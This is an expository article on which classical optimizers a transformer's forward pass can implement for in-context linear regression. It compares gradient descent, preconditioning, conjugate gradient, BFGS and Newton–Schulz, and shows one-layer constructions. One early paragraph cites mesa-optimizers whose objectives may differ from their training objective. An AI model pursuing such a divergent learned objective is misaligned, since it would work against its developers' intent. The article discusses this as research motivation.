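# Which classical optimizers can a transformer's forward pass implement, and how can we tell?

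## What does it mean to say that a forward pass runs an optimizer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights stay fixed after training, but the transformer can still pick up a new task from its input alone. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give the example of a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat* and then ends on *chien*. A language model continues with *dog*. Researchers use the term in-context learning for prediction from examples in the prompt with the weights unchanged.

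Nobody wrote a learning procedure into the network, so something in the forward pass (one run from input to output, layer by layer) has to do the job that fitting a model does in ordinary statistics. One hypothesis is that the forward pass runs a known optimizer, a step-by-step procedure such as gradient descent that starts from a poor guess at a model's parameters and improves it until the error on the examples is small. The layers would then be the steps. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) makes a strong version of this claim, that training on next-token prediction installs a gradient-based optimizer in the network. Researchers have since proposed more candidates, and *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists least squares, gradient descent, preconditioned gradient descent and Newton-type methods, all supported by published work.

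Whether a forward pass runs an optimizer matters partly for AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself runs an optimization process, and warned that its objective might differ from the one its programmers trained it on. A small transformer that runs gradient descent on its prompt would be about the simplest real example. The question also matters in practice, because if a network runs a known algorithm, we can use what is known about that algorithm, including where it fails, to predict the network's behavior.

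### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and usually short lists of numbers taken directly from the problem in the experiments on optimizers. Each token has a vector, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. This running total is called the residual stream. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

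Attention works like this. From the vector eᵢ of each token, the layer computes a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a query vector qᵢ, each by multiplying eᵢ with a learned matrix. To update token j, it takes the dot product of qⱼ with every key, turns these scores into weights, and adds the weighted sum of the values, passed through one more learned matrix P:

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vᵢ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ·qⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(kᵣ·qⱼ)

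The exponentiating and normalising is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so what token j receives is an average of the values. (Practical models also divide the scores by a constant and run several of these operations, called heads, side by side in each layer.) Linear attention leaves the softmax out and uses the raw scores as weights:

eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ (kᵢ·qⱼ) vᵢ

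Linear attention removes the softmax, so the attention weights can be negative and can sum to anything. Theorists like this version because they can write down exactly what a stack of layers computes: keys, values and queries are all linear in the token vectors, so each layer is a cubic polynomial of its input. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) built their argument on it in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Much of the theory in this field concerns linear attention, while much of the evidence about ordinary transformers concerns softmax attention, and results do not automatically carry over from one to the other.

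### The standard test problem

It is hard to look for an optimizer in language tasks, because nobody can write down the answer the optimizer should reach. Garg and colleagues used linear regression instead. Each prompt has its own hidden weight vector w. The prompt contains inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by an unlabeled query x. The network has to output w·x. Since w changes from prompt to prompt, the network cannot store the answer in its weights and has to work it out from the examples.

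In the main experiment, the inputs had 20 dimensions, and both the inputs and w came from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each prompt held up to 40 examples. The network was a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters. It was trained from scratch only on such prompts, for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step.

The yardstick was least squares. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and y the vector of labels. Least squares picks the weight vector that minimises ‖Xw − y‖², and the shortest such vector if there are several. When there are enough examples it has a closed form:

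ŵ = S⁻¹Xᵀy, with S = XᵀX

S is the Gram matrix of the inputs. With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse, so a pseudo-inverse replaces it and the answer is only the part of w that lies in the directions the examples cover. With 20 or more examples and no noise, as here, least squares recovers w exactly. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on the size of the weight vector, which changes the formula to (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy and pulls the answer towards zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that ridge regression is the statistically right choice when the labels are noisy and w is Gaussian.

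The network came close to least squares at every prompt length. On a scale where always predicting zero gives a squared error of about 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Simpler rules, such as averaging the labels of the nearest inputs, did far worse. Garg and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the network had memorised weight vectors during training and looked up the nearest one. Training used 32 million of them, but even the best match among those would give an error of around 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors did about as well, even though the best match among those would give an error of around 0.5.

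So the network had some procedure that works on weight vectors it had not seen before, but this doesn't show how general the procedure is. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads on polynomials in one variable whose coefficients lay between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the squared error was about 0.00001, but it rose to 27 when the test coefficients ranged from −10 to 10, whereas least squares stays exact on both ranges. The labels are ten times larger in the second test, which would account for a hundredfold rise in squared error, but the actual rise was about three-millionfold.

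The 2022 result also does not show which procedure the network uses. Gradient descent reaches the least-squares answer if it runs long enough, and so do the faster methods that compete with it, so an error close to that of least squares is consistent with all of them. The methods differ in the route they take and in what slows them down, and these differences depend on the eigenvalues of S. Each eigenvalue measures how much the examples vary along one direction. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. When κ is large, some component of w barely affects the labels, and methods differ greatly in how many steps they need to recover it. κ can be large even in this easy test problem. For Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, it is typically a few tens with 40 examples but in the thousands with exactly 20, which may be part of why the network's error was about thirty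 times larger with 20 examples.

### One layer, one step

An optimizer's state is its current weight vector, which it replaces with a better one at each step. The slogan "one layer, one step" matches the network after k layers with the optimizer after k steps. But a transformer has no component designated to hold the current weight vector. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) proposed that the network encodes a smaller model in its activations and updates that model as examples arrive.

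Von Oswald and colleagues describe a network that stores the labels and updates them, instead of storing and updating w. This works because the gradient of the squared error can be computed without w itself, from the inputs and the residuals, yᵢ − w·xᵢ, which are the parts of the labels that the current w fails to explain. Whenever gradient descent would change w by Δw, the layer subtracts Δw·xᵢ from the label stored in token i. In their phrase, "data, and not weights, are updated". The query token starts with a zero in place of its label, and the layer applies the same subtraction to it. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove that with suitable weights this slot holds exactly −w_ℓ·x after ℓ layers of linear attention, where w_ℓ is the weight vector after ℓ steps of the optimizer. The current prediction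 is the negative of this value.

For example, suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, so the hidden w is 2. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting from zero with step size 0.3, moves w to 1.5 and then to 1.875. Neither value appears anywhere in the transformer version. Its three label slots start at 2, 4 and 0. They hold 0.5, 1 and −4.5 after one layer, and 0.125, 0.25 and −5.625 after two. With more layers, they approach 0, 0 and −6.

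That works when someone has chosen the weights, or when the trained weights happen to match the chosen ones. In an ordinary trained transformer, with softmax and MLPs, nobody knows in advance whether there is an intermediate prediction or where it is, so researchers have to reconstruct it. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) train a separate readout for each layer, a linear map from that layer's hidden state to a prediction, and treat the resulting series as an optimizer's successive predictions. To get a weight vector, they hold the examples fixed, run the network on many queries, and fit a linear function to its outputs. The fitted coefficients, called the induced weights, are a fair summary of how the network behaves on that prompt, but researchers can compute them for any predictor, including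 one that never represents a weight vector.

A layer also doesn't have to correspond to exactly one optimizer step. Akyürek and colleagues' construction uses several layers in sequence for one step of gradient descent, and a single layer could compute the equivalent of several steps.

### Can be built, is learned, is used

"Transformers implement gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and the literature often slides from one to another.

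The weakest claim is that the method *can be built*, meaning that some setting of the weights makes the forward pass perform it. This is a claim about the architecture, so one can prove it by writing down the weight matrices, without training a network. We learn fairly little from this alone, because transformers can approximate a very wide range of procedures. A construction becomes informative when it is small, say one layer per step and modest width, because a network of realistic size could then contain it. Even so, as Zhao stresses, it doesn't guarantee that training will find those weights.

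Saying that a transformer *learns* the method is a claim about training. Von Oswald and colleagues doubted that training finds weights like those in Akyürek and colleagues' construction, and their own construction was simple enough to compare directly with the weights of a trained layer. Ahn and colleagues analysed mathematically which weights minimise the training error. But proving that certain weights are optimal, or that training could stop at them, does not prove that training reaches them. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out this gap in the results for several layers. The training data also matters. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that constructions, and experiments on networks trained only on regression prompts, are weak evidence about a language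 model whose in-context learning emerged from ordinary text.

The strongest claim is that the method *is used*, meaning that the network's predictions depend on this computation. A trained network might contain something that looks like a gradient step but get its answer another way. If a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity out of the hidden states, accurately recovers the least-squares weight vector, this shows that the information is present but not that anything downstream uses it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) both make this distinction between correlation and causation. To test for causation, both use activation patching, which overwrites one internal quantity with its value from a different run, lets the forward pass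 continue, and measures the effect on the output.

In the small example above, one would change the 0.5 in the first label slot after layer one to another number. If the network uses gradient descent, its final answer should move to where gradient descent would go from the altered residuals, which one can calculate beforehand. If the answer doesn't change, the network didn't use the 0.5 to compute it. Hubinger and colleagues made much the same point in 2019, when they defined an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

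## How do the candidate optimizers differ on a least-squares problem?

All the candidates minimise the same loss, half the squared error on the prompt's examples, ½‖Xw − y‖². Its gradient is Sw − Xᵀy, where S = XᵀX, and is zero at the least-squares solution ŵ. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is S. Because S doesn't change with w, we can write an exact formula for w after k steps of each method.

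Every method below starts from w = 0. We write λ for an eigenvalue of S, λmax for the largest, and λmin for the smallest nonzero one. If a prompt has fewer examples than dimensions, some eigenvalues are zero, and w stays at zero in the directions the examples don't cover.

### Gradient descent and the spectral filter

Gradient descent with step size η repeats

w ← w − η(Sw − Xᵀy)

Since Xᵀy = Sŵ, each step multiplies the gap ŵ − w by the matrix I − ηS. Along an eigenvector of S, this matrix acts as the single number 1 − ηλ. After k steps, the fraction of ŵ still missing in that direction is therefore

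(1 − ηλ)ᵏ

This function of λ is the spectral filter of gradient descent. Gradient descent converges fastest along directions with large eigenvalues, where the inputs vary a lot, and slowest along directions with small eigenvalues. Every method in this section has such a filter, and comparing the filters is the clearest way to compare the methods.

The same step size has to suit all directions. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (Dolean and Tabeart, 2026) gives an example with eigenvalues 1 and 9. With η = 0.2, the factors are 0.8 and −0.8, so the gap shrinks by a fifth per step in both directions, though in the second w overshoots the correct value and comes back. With η = 2/9, the second factor is −1, and w jumps between zero and twice the correct value forever in that direction.

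In general, gradient descent converges only if η lies strictly between 0 and 2/λmax. The best constant step is 2/(λmin + λmax), which multiplies the error by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. Cutting the error to a fraction ε of its starting value takes about (κ/2) ln(1/ε) steps, or about 691 for a million-fold reduction when κ = 100.

Ridge regression has a filter too. With penalty ρ, it leaves out a fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) of ŵ's component at eigenvalue λ. Gradient descent stopped after k steps behaves roughly like ridge regression with ρ = 1/(ηk). At λ = ρ, ridge leaves out half of the component and gradient descent leaves out about 37%. When labels are noisy, a solver does better if it stops short of least squares, so a network trained on noisy prompts may look like an optimizer that hasn't converged when it is close to the best answer.

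### Preconditioning

A preconditioner is a matrix A that rescales the gradient before the step:

w ← w − A(Sw − Xᵀy)

Each step now multiplies the gap by I − AS, so the speed depends on the eigenvalues of AS instead of those of S. The ideal choice, A = S⁻¹, finishes in one step, but computing it is as hard as solving the original problem.

A fixed preconditioner A is stored in the transformer's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. It can help a great deal if all prompts stretch the inputs in the same way. For example, if S is always close to diag(100, 1), then A = diag(0.01, 1) removes nearly all the difficulty. But if half the prompts instead have S close to diag(1, 100), each diagonal entry of A has to work for both 100 and 1, and A does no better than a plain step size. Fu and colleagues use this in a test that draws new random eigenvectors for every prompt, so that with high probability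 no fixed preconditioner works across the data.

A prompt-dependent preconditioner avoids this limitation by computing A from the examples. One version that takes little computation divides each coordinate of the gradient by the matching diagonal entry of S. Dolean and Tabeart identify this version with the classical Jacobi method. Either kind of preconditioner lowers the effective condition number. But if A stays the same from step to step, each step still multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor, as in gradient descent.

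### Momentum and conjugate gradient

Momentum adds a fraction θ of the previous move to each gradient step:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Swₖ − Xᵀy) + θ(wₖ − wₖ₋₁)

This is Polyak's heavy-ball method. With η = 4/(√λmax + √λmin)² and θ = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))², each step eventually multiplies the error by about (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). At κ = 100 this factor is 9/11, or about 0.82, compared with 0.98 for gradient descent.

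To see why momentum helps, consider any method that builds its k-th answer from the gradients it has computed so far. D'Aspremont, Scieur and Taylor (2021), in *Acceleration Methods*, show that the filter of such a method is always a polynomial P(λ) of degree at most k, with P(0) = 1. Gradient descent uses the polynomial (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, which is a rather poor choice. It is tiny in the middle of the range from λmin to λmax and much larger at the ends. The Chebyshev method instead uses the polynomial whose largest absolute value on that range is as small as possible. In practice it is a momentum method whose two coefficients change from step to step, and they settle down to the heavy-ball values. Its error after k steps is at most

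2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ

times the starting error, so the number of steps is of order √κ log(1/ε). For κ = 100 and a million-fold reduction, 73 steps are enough.

Numerical analysts call methods of this family Krylov methods. After k steps, the weight vector is a combination of Xᵀy, SXᵀy, …, Sᵏ⁻¹Xᵀy, because each step adds only one more multiplication by S. D'Aspremont and colleagues also give a matching lower bound. If the dimension exceeds the number of steps, there is a problem with condition number κ for every Krylov method on which it does no better than the Chebyshev guarantee, so no choice of coefficients can beat √κ in the worst case.

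The Chebyshev method needs λmin and λmax in advance, and it uses the same polynomial for every problem with those limits. Conjugate gradient works out its coefficients from the problem itself. It keeps a residual r, which is the negative gradient, and a search direction p. Both start at Xᵀy. Each step does the following:

1. Set a = ‖r‖² / (pᵀSp), the distance along p at which the loss is lowest.
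2. Move to w + ap.
3. Compute the new residual r′ = r − aSp.
4. Set the new direction to r′ + (‖r′‖²/‖r‖²)p, and replace r by r′.

Conjugate gradient's search directions are conjugate, meaning that pᵀSq = 0 for any two of them, so each new step keeps the loss minimized along the earlier directions. After k steps, it has the lowest loss that any Krylov method could reach in k steps. Equivalently, it does at least as well as the best polynomial filter of degree k for that problem (Chewi, 2026, *Lectures on Optimization*). The Chebyshev bound therefore also applies to conjugate gradient, with error measured by the square root of the excess loss.

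But 73 steps is only an upper bound. Chewi notes that conjugate gradient reaches the exact answer in at most d steps, because there can be no more than d conjugate directions in d dimensions. With exact arithmetic, it therefore needs at most 20 steps on the standard 20-dimensional test problem, whatever κ is, though rounding errors can delay it.

Conjugate gradient can finish even sooner when S has few distinct eigenvalues, as Forsgren and Odland (2014) point out in *On the connection between the conjugate gradient method and quasi-Newton methods*. Suppose S has ten eigenvalues equal to 1 and ten equal to 100. The polynomial (1 − λ)(1 − λ/100) has degree 2 and is zero at both values, so conjugate gradient finishes in 2 steps. Gradient descent with its best constant step size still needs 691 steps. Both counts are for a condition number of 100. The number of steps conjugate gradient takes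 depends on the whole spectrum, while the guarantee for gradient descent depends only on the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

This matters when designing test data for transformers. Fu and colleagues draw the inputs for their ill-conditioned test using a covariance matrix with just two distinct eigenvalues, 100 and 1. Because S is computed from a finite sample, its eigenvalues spread into two clusters. These clusters are harder for conjugate gradient than two exact values, but easier than eigenvalues scattered throughout the range with the same κ.

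Conjugate gradient also differs from the methods with fixed coefficients in how its predictions depend on the labels. For gradient descent, heavy-ball and Chebyshev, the k-th prediction is a linear function of the labels, so the prediction for the sum of two sets of labels is the sum of the predictions for each set. Conjugate gradient computes both of its coefficients from r, which depends on the labels, so its intermediate predictions are not linear in the labels, although its final prediction is.

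### Exact Newton and BFGS

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian:

w ← w − S⁻¹(Sw − Xᵀy) = ŵ

Newton's method solves a least-squares problem in one step from any starting point, regardless of κ. Saying that a network "runs Newton's method" on linear regression therefore means little more than that it outputs the least-squares answer. The work is in computing S⁻¹, and the interesting claims are about how a network does that.

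Quasi-Newton methods estimate the Hessian from successive gradients. BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, keeps an estimate B of S. At each step it solves Bp = −(Sw − Xᵀy) for a direction p, moves some distance along p, and updates

B ← B − (Bp)(Bp)ᵀ / (pᵀBp) + (Sp)(Sp)ᵀ / (pᵀSp)

After this update, Bp = Sp for the direction p just used. The formula contains Sp, which can be computed without access to S because the change in the gradient over the step is a multiple of Sp. L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, stores only the last few steps and rebuilds its estimate from them.

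The direction p is the gradient descent direction when B = I and the Newton direction when B = S. BFGS usually starts with B = I and moves B towards S. On a quadratic loss, if BFGS starts from B = I and uses exact line search, meaning that it always moves to the lowest point along p, it visits exactly the same weight vectors as conjugate gradient. It therefore needs as many steps as conjugate gradient, which is a first-order method. Forsgren and Odland describe this equivalence as well known and work out exactly which updates of B produce it.

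With exact line search, BFGS and conjugate gradient take the same steps on a least-squares problem. Each BFGS direction is a combination of the gradients so far and is conjugate to all the earlier directions. Only one direction, up to length, satisfies both conditions, and conjugate gradient uses it too. The length doesn't matter because exact line search chooses how far to move. The argument needs a quadratic loss, and the two methods differ on general convex functions.

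The result holds for a family of quasi-Newton updates. Dixon showed in 1972 that BFGS, the older DFP update and the rest of their family produce identical steps under exact line search from the same start, as *Non-asymptotic Global Convergence Rates of BFGS with Exact Line Search* (2024) recounts. The result is therefore unaffected by an error in Fu and colleagues' appendix, which prints the DFP formula under the name BFGS. The result can also hold with limited memory. *Finite Newton-Step Generation via Subspace Quasi-Newton Methods for Quadratic Problems* (Ansari-Önnestam and Forsgren, 2024) considers "memoryless" BFGS, the extreme case, which discards B at every step and rebuilds it from the identity and the latest direction. With exact line search, it also takes the same steps as conjugate gradient.

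On least squares, BFGS with exact line search and an identity starting matrix is the same method as conjugate gradient. It is therefore a Krylov method with a filter of degree k after k steps, and the √κ lower bound applies to it. Fu and colleagues report that a trained transformer converges about as fast as BFGS but faster than conjugate gradient, which is puzzling if the two are the same method. Their BFGS must have used different step lengths or a different starting matrix, or rounding errors must have made the two methods produce different results.

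### Newton–Schulz iteration

Newton–Schulz iteration, which Fu and colleagues call Iterative Newton, computes the inverse of S by multiplication and subtraction alone. It keeps a matrix M and repeats

M ← 2M − MSM

This optimizer uses Newton's method to invert S, and the weight vector at any stage is MXᵀy, where M is the current estimate of S⁻¹. The name comes from the scalar case, where applying Newton's method to the equation 1/m = s gives the update m ← 2m − sm², which finds 1/s without dividing. For example, to invert 4 from a starting guess of 0.1, the iteration gives 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499.

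In the example, the relative error 1 − ms goes from 0.6 to 0.36, then 0.1296, then 0.0168. Each value is the square of the one before. The same holds for matrices:

I − (2M − MSM)S = I − 2MS + MSMS = (I − MS)²

Now start from M = αI, a multiple of the identity matrix. The first error matrix is I − αS, and after k iterations it is

I − MS = (I − αS)^(2ᵏ)

The weight vector is MXᵀy = MSŵ, which differs from ŵ by (I − MS)ŵ = (I − αS)^(2ᵏ) ŵ. Gradient descent with step size α leaves the same difference after 2ᵏ steps. So k iterations of Newton–Schulz starting from αI give exactly the same weight vector as 2ᵏ gradient steps, on every prompt and for every α.

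We can check this on the example with eigenvalues 1 and 9, taking ŵ = (1, 1) and α = 0.2:

| Newton–Schulz iterations | Gradient steps | Weight vector of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0.2, 1.8) |
| 1 | 2 | (0.36, 0.36) |
| 2 | 4 | (0.5904, 0.5904) |

If gradient descent takes (κ/2) ln(1/ε) steps, Newton–Schulz therefore takes the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is of order log κ + log log(1/ε). At κ = 100 with the best α, 10 Newton–Schulz iterations replace 691 gradient steps, since 691 lies between 2⁹ = 512 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

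The two terms correspond to two phases. The first lasts longer when the condition number is larger, and in the second each iteration roughly doubles the number of correct digits. After five iterations, 53% of ŵ is still missing in the directions that converge slowest. The next five iterations reduce this to 28%, 8%, 0.6%, 0.004% and about one part in a billion. Going from six correct digits to twelve takes gradient descent another 691 steps and Newton–Schulz one more iteration.

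This identity limits what an experiment can show. A single prediction cannot tell the two methods apart, because every weight vector that Newton–Schulz produces from αI is also one that gradient descent produces. They differ only in how fast they move along the same path, so the evidence has to come from how predictions change over several layers. Nor does a doubling pattern prove that a network holds an estimate of S⁻¹. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent gets the same kind of speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. (The variant is GD++, which also updates the inputs at each layer to make them better conditioned.)

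### Starting from a multiple of S

Fu and colleagues start from M = αS instead of αI. The squaring rule still applies, but the first error matrix is now I − αS², so the filter after k iterations is

(1 − αλ²)^(2ᵏ)

This is the filter of 2ᵏ gradient steps with the prompt-dependent preconditioner αS, rather than of plain gradient descent. The preconditioner slows convergence because the relevant eigenvalues are those of S², so the condition number is κ² instead of κ. With α = 1/λmax² and κ = 100, a million-fold reduction takes 18 iterations instead of 10. The best possible α would save only one iteration. The number of iterations is still of order log κ + log log(1/ε), because log κ² is only twice log κ.

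The two starts also differ in the middle of the spectrum. Along a direction whose eigenvalue is one-tenth of λmax, about 3% of ŵ's component is still missing after five iterations from I/λmax, compared with 72% from S/λmax².

Starting from αS is slower but works better when S has no inverse, as happens with fewer examples than dimensions. In a direction with λ = 0, the update reduces to M ← 2M, so if M starts at αI, it doubles there at every iteration and never converges. In exact arithmetic this doesn't affect the solution, because Xᵀy has no component in that direction, but it would magnify rounding errors. If M starts at αS, it is zero in that direction and stays zero, and M converges to the pseudo-inverse of S.

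Convergence requires 1 − αλ² to lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every nonzero eigenvalue λ, so α must be less than 2/λmax². Fu and colleagues print α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖₂, which equals 2/λmax². This makes the factor in the top direction −1, as it is for gradient descent with step size 2/λmax. The starting matrix gives that direction twice the correct weight, the first iteration reduces the weight to zero, and later iterations leave it there. In exact arithmetic, the method would never fit the direction in which the inputs vary most. Their plotted iterates do converge to least squares, so their experiments presumably used a smaller α.

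### Polynomial degree and the count of steps

Newton–Schulz escapes the √κ lower bound because it isn't a Krylov method. A Krylov method multiplies by S once per step, so its filter has degree at most k. Newton–Schulz multiplies M by itself, which doubles the degree each time. From αI the filter has degree 2ᵏ. From αS it has degree 2ᵏ⁺¹, and M itself is a polynomial in S of degree 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. The first two iterations give

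M₁ = 2αS − α²S³

M₂ = 4αS − 6α²S³ + 4α³S⁵ − α⁴S⁷

(Fu and colleagues make the same argument about degree, but several of their printed coefficients are wrong. The correct ones follow from expanding powers of 1 − αS².)

The table below gives the number of steps each optimizer takes to reduce the error by a factor of a million. For conjugate gradient, it gives the general bound, which holds for any dimension and any eigenvalues between the smallest and largest.

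| Method | Order of the step count | κ = 100 | κ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best constant step | κ log(1/ε) | 691 | 69,078 |
| Chebyshev, or conjugate gradient at worst | √κ log(1/ε) | 73 | 726 |
| Newton–Schulz from αI, best α | log κ + log log(1/ε) | 10 | 17 |
| Newton–Schulz from S/λmax² | log κ + log log(1/ε) | 18 | 31 |
| Exact Newton | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of operations per step differs between rows. Conjugate gradient multiplies a matrix by a vector once per step, which takes about d² operations. A Newton–Schulz iteration multiplies whole matrices together, which takes about d³. Solving the system outright by Gaussian elimination also takes about d³, so there is little reason to use Newton–Schulz for a single regression on an ordinary computer. But a method with few steps that each take many operations suits a transformer well, because a transformer has a fixed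 number of layers and does a lot of arithmetic in parallel within each one.

A method that doubles its degree at each iteration can need fewer than ten iterations. At κ = 100, Newton–Schulz reaches degree 1,024 in ten iterations, but a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 73 achieves the same accuracy. Chebyshev polynomials satisfy T₂ₙ(x) = 2Tₙ(x)² − 1, so a scheme built on them would pass degree 73 in seven doublings. Fu and colleagues note that transformers can represent polynomials in S with coefficients other than Newton–Schulz's. A network that converges about this fast could therefore be computing some other high-degree polynomial, possibly one that no textbook lists as an optimizer.

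## What does a single attention layer learn to compute?

Researchers understand one layer of linear attention better than any other case. They can set its weights by hand, work out which weights give the lowest training error, and in some settings prove that training reaches them. In all three cases, the layer computes one step of gradient descent from w = 0, with a preconditioner stored in its weights.

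### A gradient step written into the weights

In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each example's token is its input followed by its label, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query's token is (x, 0). For a start at w = 0, the matrices do the following:

- The key and query matrices both keep the input and set the label to zero, so example i gets the score xᵢ·x.
- The value matrix sets the input to zero and flips the sign of the label, so vᵢ = (0, −yᵢ).
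- The output matrix P multiplies the result by η/n, where η is the step size and n is the number of examples.

The query's label slot starts at zero, and the layer adds −(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) to it. One step of gradient descent from w₀ = 0 on half the mean squared error gives w₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the slot ends up holding −w₁·x, the negative of the updated model's prediction for the query x.

Take a prompt with two examples, where the hidden weight vector is (2, 1) and the query is (1, 2):

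| Input | Label | Key | Value | Score for the query | Score times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | 1 | (0, 0, −2) |
| (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −3) | 3 | (0, 0, −9) |

The last column adds up to −11 in the label slot. With η = 0.5, P multiplies this by 0.25, so the slot holds −2.75 and the prediction is its negative, 2.75. Gradient descent gives the same prediction, since w₁ = 0.25 × (5, 3) = (1.25, 0.75) and its product with the query is 2.75. The correct answer is 4, so one step gets only part of the way. The layer also changes the two examples' labels from 2 and 3 to their residuals, 0.75 and 1.

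### The weights that training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer of this kind on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions, without label noise. They compared it with the hand-built layer, whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. Multiplying the product of P and the value matrix by a constant and dividing the product of the key and query matrices by the same constant leaves the layer's function unchanged. After they corrected for this scale factor, the trained matrices matched the hand-built ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as either.

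The trained layer also failed under the same conditions as gradient descent. On inputs larger than those in training, the losses of both rose together because the step size was now too large. Both methods also diverged when the researchers applied the same layer repeatedly, but when they scaled every update to 0.75 of its size, the two losses fell together. In a one-layer network, the answer can reach the output only through that layer, so a match between the weights also shows which method the network uses.

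But a layer like this can hardly compute anything else. Its prediction is a sum of terms that contain S, Xᵀy or yᵀy, each multiplied by fixed weights and by the query. If all the labels change sign, the correct answer changes sign too, but the terms with S and yᵀy stay the same. When w and −w are equally likely, those terms only add error. The remaining term always has the form x·AXᵀy for some fixed matrix A, which is the prediction after one preconditioned gradient step from zero.

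The result also can't distinguish gradient descent from related optimizers. Momentum, conjugate gradient and BFGS initialized with the identity matrix all take their first step in the same direction, Xᵀy. Conjugate gradient does use a division that linear attention cannot perform, but only to set the length of the step.

### The best fixed preconditioner

The open question for one layer is therefore which A it learns. Ahn and colleagues answer it for noiseless labels, inputs drawn from a Gaussian with covariance Σ, and w drawn from a standard Gaussian. Their Theorem 1 gives weights that minimise the training error, and with these the layer predicts x·A(Xᵀy/n), where

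A = ((1 + 1/n)Σ + (tr Σ/n) I)⁻¹

Here tr Σ is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ. Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s, A multiplies the gradient by

1 / (s + (s + tr Σ)/n)

The first s in the denominator gives the inverse of the input covariance, Σ⁻¹. With many examples, S/n is close to Σ and the rest of the denominator vanishes, so the layer outputs nearly Σ⁻¹Σw = w. This is a Newton step, except that it uses the covariance of the training distribution instead of the prompt's S.

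The remaining part, (s + tr Σ)/n, shrinks the step when examples are few. In a short prompt, S/n differs from Σ by chance, and a large entry in A magnifies the difference. If a is the entry of A for this direction, the average squared error there is

s(1 − 2as + a²s(s + (s + tr Σ)/n))

and the formula above gives the a that minimises it. Ahn and colleagues compare this part to a regulariser whose strength adapts to the sample size. It is there even though the labels contain no noise.

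Suppose Σ = diag(1, 0.01) and each prompt has 20 examples. The denominators are 1.1005 and 0.061, so the optimal entries are about 0.91 and 16.4, whereas the plain inverse has entries 1 and 100. The error formula gives the following:

| Matrix A | Error, first direction | Error, second direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (always predict 0) | 1 | 0.0100 | 1.0100 |
| Best plain step size, 0.91 in both | 0.0913 | 0.0098 | 0.1011 |
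| Optimal, 0.91 and 16.4 | 0.0913 | 0.0084 | 0.0997 |
| Plain inverse, 1 and 100 | 0.1005 | 0.0510 | 0.1515 |

In the second direction, the plain inverse does five times worse than predicting zero. The labels consist almost entirely of the first component's contribution, and in 20 examples the two inputs will correlate a little by chance. An entry of 100 turns this small correlation into a large false estimate of the second component. The optimal entry gets close to 100 only with much longer prompts, reaching 50 at about 100 examples and 90 at about 900.

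The optimal preconditioner barely improves on a plain gradient step in this example, because the second direction accounts for only 1% of the variance of the labels. That share depends on how the hidden weight vectors are distributed. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, draw w from a Gaussian with covariance Σ⁻¹, so that every direction contributes equally to the labels. The optimal A is then an exact multiple of Σ⁻¹. In the example, without noise, its entries would be 0.87 and 87. The second entry is five times larger than before, even though the inputs and the number of examples are the same.

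So A encodes the whole training distribution, including which tasks are likely. Its rank can also be limited if the key and query matrices are narrower than the inputs. For a simplified model in which the layer receives a noisy copy of the task vector, *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives the best such layer, which keeps only the directions in which task vectors vary most and shrinks them according to the noise.

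### Noisy labels and nonlinear targets

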